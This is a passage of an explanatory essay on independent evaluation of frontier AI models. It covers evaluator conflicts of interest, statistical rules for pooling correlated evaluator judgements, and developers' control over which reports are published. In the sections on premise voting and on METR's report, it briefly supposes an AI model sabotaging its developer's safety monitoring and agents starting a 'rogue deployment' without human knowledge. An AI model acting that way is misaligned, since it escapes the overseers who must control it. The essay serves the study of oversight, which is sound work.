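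AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judging what models can do. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, similarly told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably met during their careers.

Both sides have a point. A commitment to preventing catastrophe could make evaluators too quick to see danger, while friendships with a developer's staff could make them too slow. A reader who knows only that a tie exists can't tell which way to adjust for it.

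Gaps in what evaluators look for are easier to identify. Curi of Axios reports that many evaluations lack critical components, such as a measure of how often models create software vulnerabilities. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, complained to the publication of a "performance-only view of the world". A report should name the evaluator's main funders and the team's previous employers, but a list of the threats it considered and left out may be more useful to readers. If five reports leave out the same threat, their agreement provides no evidence about that threat.

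### Why bias is easier to correct

An evaluator is biased if its errors tend to go in one direction, for example because it wants to please a developer. Suppose an evaluator always halves the odds of danger before reporting them. When its evidence supports a 70% chance of danger, or odds of 7:3, it reports odds of 7:6, or about 54%. A reader who knows this can double the reported odds and recover the 70%.

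Readers can't make such an adjustment for the benchmark with ten wrong answers in its key. If they learn of the errors, they can stop trusting the score, but they can't work out how the model would have done on ten sound questions. Someone has to correct the key and mark the model's answers again, or run a different test.

Real biases are harder to correct than this one because nobody knows their exact size. If readers know only the direction of a bias, they can treat the reported probability as a minimum or a maximum. No correction helps if an evaluator reports "not dangerous" whatever it finds.

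### What changed the auditors' reports in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects outside inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the state regulator and 473 plants.

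For about half the plants, the researchers changed the system in several ways at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors then made *back-checks*, visiting a random sample of the plants to measure the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the worst polluters cut the most.

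Once the back-checks had revealed the bias, a regulator could correct the overall violation rate from 7% to 59%, but could not correct the individual reports. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, about 56% of the plants they passed were over the limit, so a pass was almost no evidence that a particular plant complied.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the treated plants received them together. Some would also be hard to copy in AI. There are only a few dozen evaluators worldwide, and most are specialists, so a regulator choosing one at random for a biology test might have only two or three candidates. Nobody has an instrument that can measure whether a model is past a capability threshold the way an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe.

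A regulator could still do partial back-checks, for example by paying a competitor to repeat a randomly selected tenth of an evaluator's test runs. This would catch careless or dishonest reporting but not a flawed test, because the competitor would repeat the flaw.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Disclosing a conflict of interest is much easier than removing it, but disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked participants to guess the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jars more closely gave the participants suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the participants' guesses were accurate, and others when the guesses were high.

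Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about the conflict, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers discounted the advice more after disclosure, but by less than $3, which didn't make up for the extra $4 the advisers had added. The guessers' errors were largest when they knew about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure made advisers feel freer to exaggerate and gave them a reason to, since they expected guessers to discount their advice.

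Later experiments have qualified this result. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) stated their finding in their title, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Church and Kuang found that disclosure worked better alongside the power to punish biased advisers. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it.

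Disclosure therefore seems most useful when someone can act on it. The people guessing the value of the coins had no other adviser to consult. A regulator who learns of a conflict of interest before an evaluation starts can ask for a different evaluator, but one who learns of it from the final report can only guess how much to discount the findings.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the AEF-1 standard's questions about conflicts of interest leave large gaps. According to Bak-Coleman, they omit recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, are too lenient about family and friends, and allow an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Extra questions would close most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator may soften its findings to be invited back, which is harder to address with a questionnaire.

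### Two policies on payment

METR and Apollo Research have chosen nearly opposite ways of staying independent. METR refuses money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Apollo Research generally asks for the market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that a healthy evaluation industry should pay evaluators fairly, as established industries do. Apollo Research refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and removes staff from evaluations in which they have a financial interest.

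One advantage of Apollo Research's policy is that the field need not depend on a few donors, who might share the same concerns. But a fixed fee doesn't remove the incentive to please the developer, who can hire someone else next time. METR avoids the fee but still needs the developer's cooperation. It has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of these companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

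Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises this candour but answers no. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and that METR's social ties would probably disqualify it under the rules for financial auditors. METR's defenders can reply that it controls its own research methods and has published findings that embarrassed developers, including new flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. That record is some evidence against a strong bias, but we can't infer from it what METR would do if a developer threatened to cut off its access.

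Other arrangements make it hard to tell an evaluator from a supplier. Goodfire's embedded work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator's report should disclose any acquisition talks, even unsuccessful ones.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

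In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Six days later the company named Accenture as the first. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

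The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum that called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the letter's minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings. Accenture appears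 to fail the second condition.

Anthropic defended paying for the work on the grounds that it was urgent. It agreed that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but no such system exists yet. It also argued that knowing how businesses use AI would help Accenture evaluate the models. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that the deal is not exclusive and that Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once. By mid-October, METR had begun to receive employee-like access and SecureBio was working as an evaluator, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

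In the same update, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may well meet that standard, because a consultancy of its size could survive the loss of one partner. But Accenture also sells services built around Claude, so it could lose customers if it found that Claude was dangerous, even if Anthropic accepted the finding. NPR reported that the companies' press releases did not address this conflict.

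The Forum's members have an interest in the dispute too, because a rule against other commercial business would exclude many large consultancies that might compete with them for evaluation work. The rule could still be right, and the Gujarat results give good reason to worry about inspectors who need to keep a client happy.

A regulator who already has METR's report could still learn more from Accenture's than from one by another nonprofit with METR's background. Accenture's staff probably have different training and different worries, so they are less likely to repeat METR's mistakes. Accenture's bias probably leans toward reassurance, so the regulator could give its warnings more weight than its reassurances. Much of this advantage would disappear if Accenture used METR's tests.

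An article in Tech Policy Press proposes replacing direct payment with a common AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. An evaluator's income would then depend less on any one developer. But if developers still chose their own evaluators and nobody checked the results, the fund would copy only part of what Duflo and colleagues tested.

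Even a fund with no industry money could pay five evaluators to run the same benchmark, with the same ten wrong answers in its answer key. It would do better to pay one of them to check the key and another to write new questions.

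## Combining judgements whose errors are correlated

Even evaluators who all use the same faulty answer key learn something about the model. A regulator therefore needs a *pooling rule*, a formula that combines several probabilities into one, that avoids counting the same evidence or mistake more than once. If our five evaluators each report 70%, the right answer could be anywhere from 70%, if their errors overlap completely, to 98.6%, if their errors don't overlap at all.

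### How many evaluators five are worth

Suppose five evaluators each estimate how many percentage points a model adds to a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task. Each estimate is the truth plus an error. The errors average zero over many models and all have the same variance, σ², which is the average squared error. Their correlation, ρ, is 0 if knowing one evaluator's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if all five make the same error.

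We can think of each error as a shared part plus a private part. If ρ is 0.6, the shared part accounts for 60% of the variance and the private part for 40%. Averaging five estimates reduces the private variance to a fifth, but leaves the shared part as it was, because all five estimates contain it:

variance of the average = 0.6σ² + 0.4σ²/5 = 0.68σ²

With n evaluators and any correlation ρ, the same reasoning gives

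variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of evaluators:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Five evaluators whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 ÷ 3.4, or 1.47, independent evaluators. As more evaluators are added, their individual errors average out but their shared errors remain, so the effective number approaches 1/ρ, here 1.67, and stays below two even with a thousand evaluators.

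*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) shows how to combine dependent sources, which is fairly simple when their errors follow a bell curve. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) then derives the effective number of independent sources. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) calls the result surprising, because an extra correlated expert usually adds very little.

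Four evaluators whose errors are correlated at 0.6 have an effective number of 1.43. Adding a fifth with the same correlation raises that number by only 0.04, while adding one whose errors are independent of theirs raises it by 1, about 24 times as much.

### Solving the running example

Combining reports of 70% into one probability requires a few more assumptions. Suppose each evaluator's evidence can be summarised as a single score. The scores follow a bell curve centred above zero for models past the threshold, and one centred equally far below zero for models short of it. The spread of the scores and the correlation between them are the same in both groups. Everyone starts from a probability of 50%, and no evaluator has seen another's report.

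Under these assumptions, Bayes' rule says to average the evaluators' log odds (the logarithms of their odds) and multiply the result by the effective number. When all the reports are the same, this means raising the odds to the power of the effective number. Each report of 70% is odds of 7:3, so

combined odds = (7/3)^1.47 ≈ 3.5

which is a probability of 78%. With independent evidence the power would be 5, and the answer 98.6%.

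| Correlation of errors | Effective number for five evaluators | Ceiling for any number | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | None | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 10 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 5 | 91% |
| 0.4 | 1.92 | 2.5 | 84% |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.67 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% |

Much of the harm from correlated errors arises even when the correlation is small. A correlation of 0.2 raises the chance that all five evaluators are wrong from 1.4% to about 9%. Suppose five evaluators each report 70% and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. If the regulator replaced one of them with an independent evaluator who also reported 70%, the combined probability would rise from 78% to 89%.

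The same correlation can produce different answers. Suppose that, instead of the bell curves, there is a 60% chance that all five evaluators are in effect running one test and a 40% chance that their tests are independent. The correlation between any two evaluators is still 0.6, but five alarms now imply a probability of only 73%. A regulator should therefore treat 78% as a rough figure, and would do better to report the range of answers for several plausible correlations.

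### How large the correlation might be

No one seems to have measured how strongly AI evaluators' errors are correlated, so any estimate has to come from other fields. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied an American survey in which about 40 professional forecasters predict the economy each quarter. The correlation between their errors was about 0.8 for economic growth and 0.6 for inflation. Averaging five forecasts of the next quarter's growth reduced the squared error by 16%, and averaging 15 reduced it by 18%. For inflation, the reductions were 34% and 39%.

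Some of that correlation comes from events that no forecaster could have foreseen, such as the pandemic recession, which made all their forecasts wrong at once. Evaluators judge a model that already exists, so their errors may be less correlated.

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu list similar or higher figures from earlier research, including 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These are correlations between the experts' judgements, but the formula requires the correlation between their errors. That is likely to be smaller, since competent experts agree partly because they are right.

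AI judges offer a closer comparison, since some evaluators already use AI to read their transcripts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most of 100 people had said. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority answer was right 72% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time.

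When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time; had their errors been independent, that figure would have been 99.99%. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But Kohli found about the same effective number, between 2.0 and 2.5, on other tasks.

Different models from the same company add even less. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops, and estimated that they were worth 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families, so switching to another company's model helped more than writing a new prompt. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured correlations of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, for which another AI had written the reference answers. The *RoPoLL* correlations are between scores, not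 errors, so they may be too high for the same reason as the medical and sports figures.

If the correlation between AI evaluators' errors is between 0.3 and 0.8, five reports of a 70% probability of danger imply a combined probability between 73% and 87%. That range is wide, but it excludes both the 70% a regulator would get by averaging the reports and the 98.6% they would get by treating them as independent.

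### The main pooling rules

Pooling rules give the most varied results when evaluators disagree. The table applies five rules to three sets of reports, again with a starting probability of 50%.

| Pooling rule | Five at 70% | Four at 70%, one at 1% | Four at 20%, one at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70% | 56% | 34% |
| Median | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Average of log odds | 70% | 44% | 34% |
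| Log odds × 1.47 (errors correlated at 0.6) | 78% | 41% | 27% |
| Log odds × 5 (independent errors) | 98.6% | 23% | 3% |

The plain average of the five evaluators' reports, which statisticians call the linear pool, is exactly right if they used rival methods, only one of which is sound, and each is equally likely to be the sound one. Averaging suits a dispute about how to read the same evidence, but it is a poor way to combine separate pieces of evidence, because five people who each have a different reason to say 70% should together be more than 70% sure.

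The median, or middle report, protects against an evaluator who is careless or wants to sway the result. In the second column, the evaluator who reported 1% has no effect on the median. That would be a drawback if the 1% rested on excellent evidence.

Averaging log odds gives extreme reports a lot of influence. A report of 1% means odds of 99 to 1 against danger, which requires far stronger evidence than a report of 30%. The other evaluators should defer to someone who has such evidence, but the result is misleading if that person chose 1% only because it is a round number. A report of exactly 0% would make the combined probability zero whatever the others reported, so a regulator using this rule should refuse reports of 0% and 100%.

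### Extremising

*Extremising* means moving a pooled probability further from the middle. The last two rows of the table are examples, and in both the effective number determines how far the probability moves.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why average forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. First, if the best estimate is 99%, a forecaster who errs upward can be off by at most one point, while one who errs downward can be off by 50, so the errors pull the average towards the middle. The median largely avoids this problem. Second, forecasters move their estimates towards 50% because they know they are missing information. Each of them may be right to do so, but the group as a whole has much of the information its individual members lack, so the median also tends to be too close to 50%.

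Baron and colleagues tested the idea on 80 questions about world events, with nearly 2,000 forecasters. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Among forecasters who rated themselves more expert, the average forecast scored 0.187, and raising its odds to the power 2.43 lowered the score to 0.148. The median improved less, from 0.176 to 0.160, with a power of 1.78. These results probably overstate the gains somewhat, because the researchers chose each power to fit the same questions on which they measured the improvement.

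Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, developed a rule for combining forecasts that works on log odds and has one adjustable number. It beat several widely used rules on more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events.

Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, worried that such results came from choosing the power in hindsight, and so tried a power from a theoretical paper by Neyman and Roughgarden, which approaches about 1.73 in large groups. The test used 899 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus:

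| Pooling rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Same forecast (36%) for every question | 0.230 |
| Plain average | 0.138 |
| Median | 0.134 |
| Average of log odds | 0.130 |
| Log odds, extremised away from 50% | 0.126 |
| Log odds, extremised away from 36% | 0.120 |

The last score is slightly too good because it relies on the 36% figure, the share of questions that turned out "yes", which nobody could have known exactly in advance. The choice of rule makes a real but modest difference, and most of the improvement comes from having a group of forecasters at all.

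Neyman has said he strongly suspects groups should extremise less when their forecasts are close together, because agreement suggests that the members know the same things. In the running example, the five identical reports may likewise contain little more than one evaluator's evidence.

Diebold and colleagues show that when errors are equally large and equally correlated, equal weights are the best of all weights that add up to one. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal. These results are compatible because Satopää and Ungar don't limit themselves to weights that add up to one. They take the average and then push it away from the starting value.

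It is hard to decide how far to push AI evaluators' combined probability away from 50%. According to *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, forecasters usually choose the amount that would have worked best on past questions. A regulator has no such record for catastrophic dangers, and would have to guess how correlated the evaluators' errors are. Evaluators may also be overconfident. Baron and colleagues found some groups whose forecasts needed a power below 1, which moves them towards 50%.

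### Pushing away from the starting point

Many extremising rules push probabilities away from 50%. For rare dangers, that can be the wrong direction.

For the two evaluators who each started at 10% and reached 40% on independent evidence, the right combined answer is 80%. A rule that squares the odds to push them away from 50% would turn 40% into 31%, because it is below 50%. The combined estimate would then be lower than either evaluator's, even though both found evidence of greater danger.

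Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, using the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 40% is more extreme there than one of 30%, even though it is closer to 50%. They explain that a plain average counts the starting probability too often. Each forecaster's 40% already includes the starting 10%, so averaging two forecasts gives that 10% twice the weight it should have.

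The remedy is to pool the likelihood ratios and apply them to the starting odds once:

combined odds = starting odds × (likelihood ratio)^effective number

Each evaluator's ratio in this case is 6. If their errors correlate at 0.6, the effective number of the two is 1.25, and the combined odds are 1/9 × 6^1.25, or slightly better than even. The answer is 51%, well below the 80% for independent evidence but still above either report. A regulator can calculate this only if the evaluators state where they started. (If their ratios differ, the regulator averages the logarithms of the ratios first.)

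### Counting shared evidence twice

The formulas so far account only for overlap in evaluators' errors. Evaluators can also share good evidence, and then pooling their judgements can go wrong even if nobody has made a mistake.

Suppose five evaluators all read the same worrying study by the developer, which has a likelihood ratio of 9. Each then runs its own test, independent of the others, with a likelihood ratio of 2 if it raises an alarm and 1/2 if it doesn't. None of the tests raises an alarm. Each evaluator starts from 50%, or even odds, multiplies by 9 and by 1/2 to get odds of 9:2, and reports 82%.

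The plain average is therefore 82%, and multiplying the five reported odds gives 99.9%. Both are far too high. The developer's study and each of the five tests should count once, so the correct odds are 9 × (1/2)^5, or 9:32, a probability of 22%. The evidence as a whole is reassuring, even though all five evaluators honestly reported 82%.

Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information reduces how far a decision-maker should extremise, and can mean they should do the opposite. In this example, no fixed adjustment to 82% would be reliable. If the developer's study had been only mildly worrying, with a ratio of 2.25, and all five tests had raised alarms, each evaluator would still have reported 82%, but the correct answer would have been 98.6%.

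The remedy is the same as for evaluators who have read each other's work. Each gives the likelihood ratio from its own tests separately. If each also lists the outside evidence it relied on, the regulator can count the developer's study once. Some evaluators may find the separation difficult, because reading the study will have affected how they interpreted their own results.

### Asking evaluators to predict each other's answers

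Another approach is to ask each person for their own answer and for a prediction of what others will say. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Its example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, and expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but also expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, and the method selects it even if most people answer yes.

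This method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote when tested on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks.

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, adapted the idea to numerical estimates. Each person gives an estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's. If the actual average is higher than the predicted one, the method raises it further by the difference between them, and if it is lower, the method lowers it by the difference. They call this *pivoting*.

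Suppose a developer's trial found that a model adds 10 percentage points to novices' success rate. Five evaluators know this result, and each runs a private trial of the same size. The private trials find 30 points on average. Each evaluator gives equal weight to the two trials it knows about, so the average report is 20. Each also expects the others' private results to be close to its own report, so the average prediction of the others' reports is halfway between 10 and 20, or 15. The average report is 5 points higher than the average prediction, and pivoting adds this difference to the average report, which raises the estimate from 20 to 25. Someone who had seen all six trials would estimate about 27.

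In three experiments, one with artificial information and two with real-world forecasts, Palley and Soll found that this simple version could do significantly better than the plain average.

Pivoting works less well on the five reports of 82%. Because each evaluator thinks the model is probably dangerous, it expects most of the other tests to raise an alarm and predicts an average report of 90%. The actual average is 8 points lower, so pivoting reduces 82% to 74%, which is in the right direction but still far from 22%. The vote-based method wouldn't help, because everyone says "dangerous" and no answer can be more popular than that.

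With only five evaluators, one odd prediction can also move the result a lot. An evaluator who understood the formula could raise the final figure by deliberately predicting a low average. Collecting the predictions would still be useful to a regulator, mainly as a warning sign. If every evaluator expected the others to be more alarmed than they were, the regulator should look for something alarming that they had all read.

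### Votes on premises and on the conclusion

Some threats depend on several conditions at once. A model could sabotage its developer's safety monitoring only if it had the ability to do it, the inclination to try, and an opportunity, such as access to the right systems. Suppose the five evaluators judge each condition separately:

| Evaluator | Ability | Inclination | Opportunity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
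| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, a majority of the evaluators says it holds, and together the conditions imply that the threat is real. Yet all five evaluators conclude that it isn't. None of them has reasoned badly, but the regulator gets opposite answers depending on whether it takes a vote on the conditions or on the conclusion. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because panels of judges can run into it.

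Suppose each evaluator is right about each condition 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. When the threat is real, majority votes on the three conditions detect it 59% of the time, while a vote on the conclusion detects it only 22% of the time. This is because an evaluator has to get all three conditions right to vote yes on the conclusion, and most don't. But voting on the conditions also produces more false alarms. When only two conditions hold, it wrongly finds a threat 11% of the time, compared with 3% for a vote on the conclusion.

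Voting on the conditions therefore seems better for severe threats. It also lets the regulator rely on the evaluators who tested each condition, so a specialist in scheming need not vote on network permissions.

The conflict is smaller if evaluators report probabilities instead of answering yes or no. Suppose every "yes" in the table stands for 80% and every "no" for 20%, and the conditions are independent of each other. Averaging the evaluators' probabilities for each condition and multiplying the three averages gives 18%. Averaging their probabilities for the whole threat gives 11%. A regulator would probably respond to these two figures in much the same way.

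### Acting on the most alarmed evaluator

Restricting a model as soon as any evaluator raises an alarm gives every evaluator a veto over release. Whether that is wise depends on how much worse a missed danger would be than a false alarm.

In the running example, one alarm and four reassuring results leave a 7% probability of danger if the evidence is independent. The regulator should then restrict the model if a missed danger is more than about 13 times as bad as a needless restriction. If it is more than 69 times as bad, the regulator should restrict the model even when no evaluator raises an alarm, because the probability of danger is still 1.4%. Acting on the most alarmed evaluator is therefore the best policy when a missed danger is between 13 and 69 times as bad as a needless restriction. If only 10% of models are dangerous before any evaluation, the range becomes 114 to 622.

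A lone alarm matters more when errors are correlated. Under the bell-curve assumptions with a correlation of 0.6, the four reassuring results are much weaker evidence than they appear, and the probability of danger after one alarm is 32%. Restriction is then the better choice if missing a danger is at least just over twice as bad as restricting unnecessarily.

A single positive result also deserves more weight when the test rarely gives false positives. Suppose evaluators test whether a model can break into a hardened system, and 40% of models past the danger threshold succeed but only 1% of models short of it do. If the model starts with a 50% probability of being dangerous and one of five independent evaluators gets it to succeed, that probability rises to 84% despite the four failures, because a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. A plain average of the five reports would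 be 50%, and a majority would vote that the model was safe.

Always acting on the most alarmed evaluator, though, has serious drawbacks. In the running example, this rule would restrict 83% of harmless models. With 20 evaluators, it would restrict 99.9% of them, so hiring more evaluators would make decisions worse. The rule would also let one biased evaluator restrict any release, and it would give developers a reason to work with as few evaluators as possible.

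A cautious regulator can pool all the evaluators' reports and restrict the model at a low probability of danger, such as 10%, rather than act on a single alarm alone. When four evaluators reported 20% and one reported 90%, the pooled probability was 27% with errors correlated at 0.6, well above that cutoff.

### Weights without a track record

Giving more weight to evaluators with better records, as expert panels in some other fields do, requires known outcomes to score their judgements against. If an AI model never causes a catastrophe, that may be because it was harmless, because the safeguards worked, or because nobody tried to misuse it. If the developer restricts the model after an alarm, people may never learn whether the alarm was right.

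Even with clear outcomes, skill takes a long time to show. Suppose one evaluator is right 80% of the time and another 70%. After both have judged 20 models, the weaker evaluator would have a record at least as good as the stronger one's about 30% of the time.

The weights also depend on the correlation. Suppose one evaluator's typical error is twice as large as another's. If their errors correlate at 0.4, the most accurate weighted average gives 94% of the weight to the better evaluator and 6% to the other. At 0.6, it gives 108% to the better one and minus 8% to the other, because the weaker evaluator's estimate is then useful mainly for showing the direction of the shared error. A regulator would struggle to defend a negative weight that depends on such a small difference in a correlation nobody has measured.

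*A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* gives this kind of estimation error as one explanation for why simple rules often do well when there are few past data. Better weights may not help much either. Kohli tried weighting the AI judges by accuracy and also tried a more elaborate statistical method. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

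Regulators could score evaluators on questions whose answers become known, such as how a model will do on another laboratory's test or whether outsiders will find a way round its safeguards within three months. Those scores would show which evaluators are habitually overconfident. But someone who is good at predicting test results may still be poor at judging whether a model would help a terrorist build a weapon.

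## Developers' control over what is published

A pooling rule can only combine the reports that reach the regulator. Suppose three of our five evaluators find alarming evidence about a model and two find reassuring evidence, all of it independent, and the developer blocks the three alarming reports. If the regulator thinks that only two evaluators tested the model, it will put the probability of danger at 16%. If it knows that five tested the model and that this developer blocks only bad news, it can infer that the three missing reports are alarming and reach the correct probability, 70%.

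What a developer gains by withholding a report therefore depends on what outsiders know about the testing.

### When everyone knows a report exists

Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, consider what buyers should infer from a seller's silence. Both assume that sellers know how good their product is and may stay silent but can't lie. If buyers know that a seller has this information, they should treat silence as bad news, so nearly every seller ends up disclosing.

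Suppose evaluators grade models from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous), all five grades are equally common, and each developer decides whether to publish its own grade. If nobody published, readers would assume the average, 3. Developers with a 1 or a 2 look better if they publish, so they do. The silent developers now have a 3, 4 or 5, which averages 4, so those with a 3 publish as well. That leaves the 4s and 5s, and the 4s publish to avoid being mistaken for 5s. Only the 5s gain nothing by publishing, so readers can treat any silent developer as a 5.

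Economists call this process *unravelling*. If it worked perfectly, nobody would need to force developers to publish. But it relies on readers being suspicious, and the urn experiments of Richardson and colleagues suggest that people often fail to ask how the reports they see came about. It also assumes that publishing harms the developer only by revealing bad news, which is untrue if the report contains trade secrets. Most importantly, readers must know that the developer has a grade.

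### When nobody knows

Ronald Dye dropped that last assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), where company managers may or may not have private information about their firm. Investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, so managers with bad news can safely say nothing.

Suppose only one developer in five has a grade. Most silent developers then have no grade to publish, and their models average 3. If developers with 4s and 5s also stay silent, the average for silent developers rises only to 3.14. A developer with a 3 still does slightly better by publishing, but one with a 4 does much better by staying silent. Developers with 4s would start to publish only if more than 83% of developers had grades.

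The same reasoning applies to a developer that can withdraw from an assessment without the public knowing. Suppose an evaluator would find something bad at 30% of developers. Out of 1,000 developers, 200 start an unannounced assessment. The 60 with bad findings withdraw before publication, and the other 140 publish. The 860 silent developers then include the 60 that withdrew and another 240 that were never assessed but would have done badly. A developer's silence therefore raises the chance of a bad finding only from 30% to about 35% (300 in 860).

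If the evaluator had announced all 200 assessments at the start, readers would see that 60 of them had produced no report. For each of those 60 developers, the chance of a bad finding would be 100%.

Secrecy gives less protection as assessments become more common. If a share *s* of developers go through secret assessments, the chance that a silent one has, or would have, a bad finding is 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7*s*):

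| Share of developers secretly assessed | Chance of a bad finding, given silence |
|---|---|
| 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 95% | 90% |

The 100% figure for announced assessments is an upper limit, because developers sometimes withdraw for reasons unrelated to the findings. If a tenth of those with good findings also withdrew, perhaps because they had no staff to check the report, 14 of the 74 missing reports would be favourable, and the chance that a missing report contained a bad finding would still be 81%.

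Silent departures also distort the published record. In this example, all 140 published reports are favourable, although 30% of the assessments found something bad.

### Silent exit in METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, it wrote the public report.

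The companies had no right to approve the public text. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But until a company had approved the first non-public fact about itself, it could leave for any reason without outsiders learning that it had taken part. All four named companies stayed, but outsiders cannot know whether any others joined and left.

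This *silent exit* came late in the process. A company could read METR's private report about itself before deciding whether to leave silently, which is the same choice that Dye's managers have.

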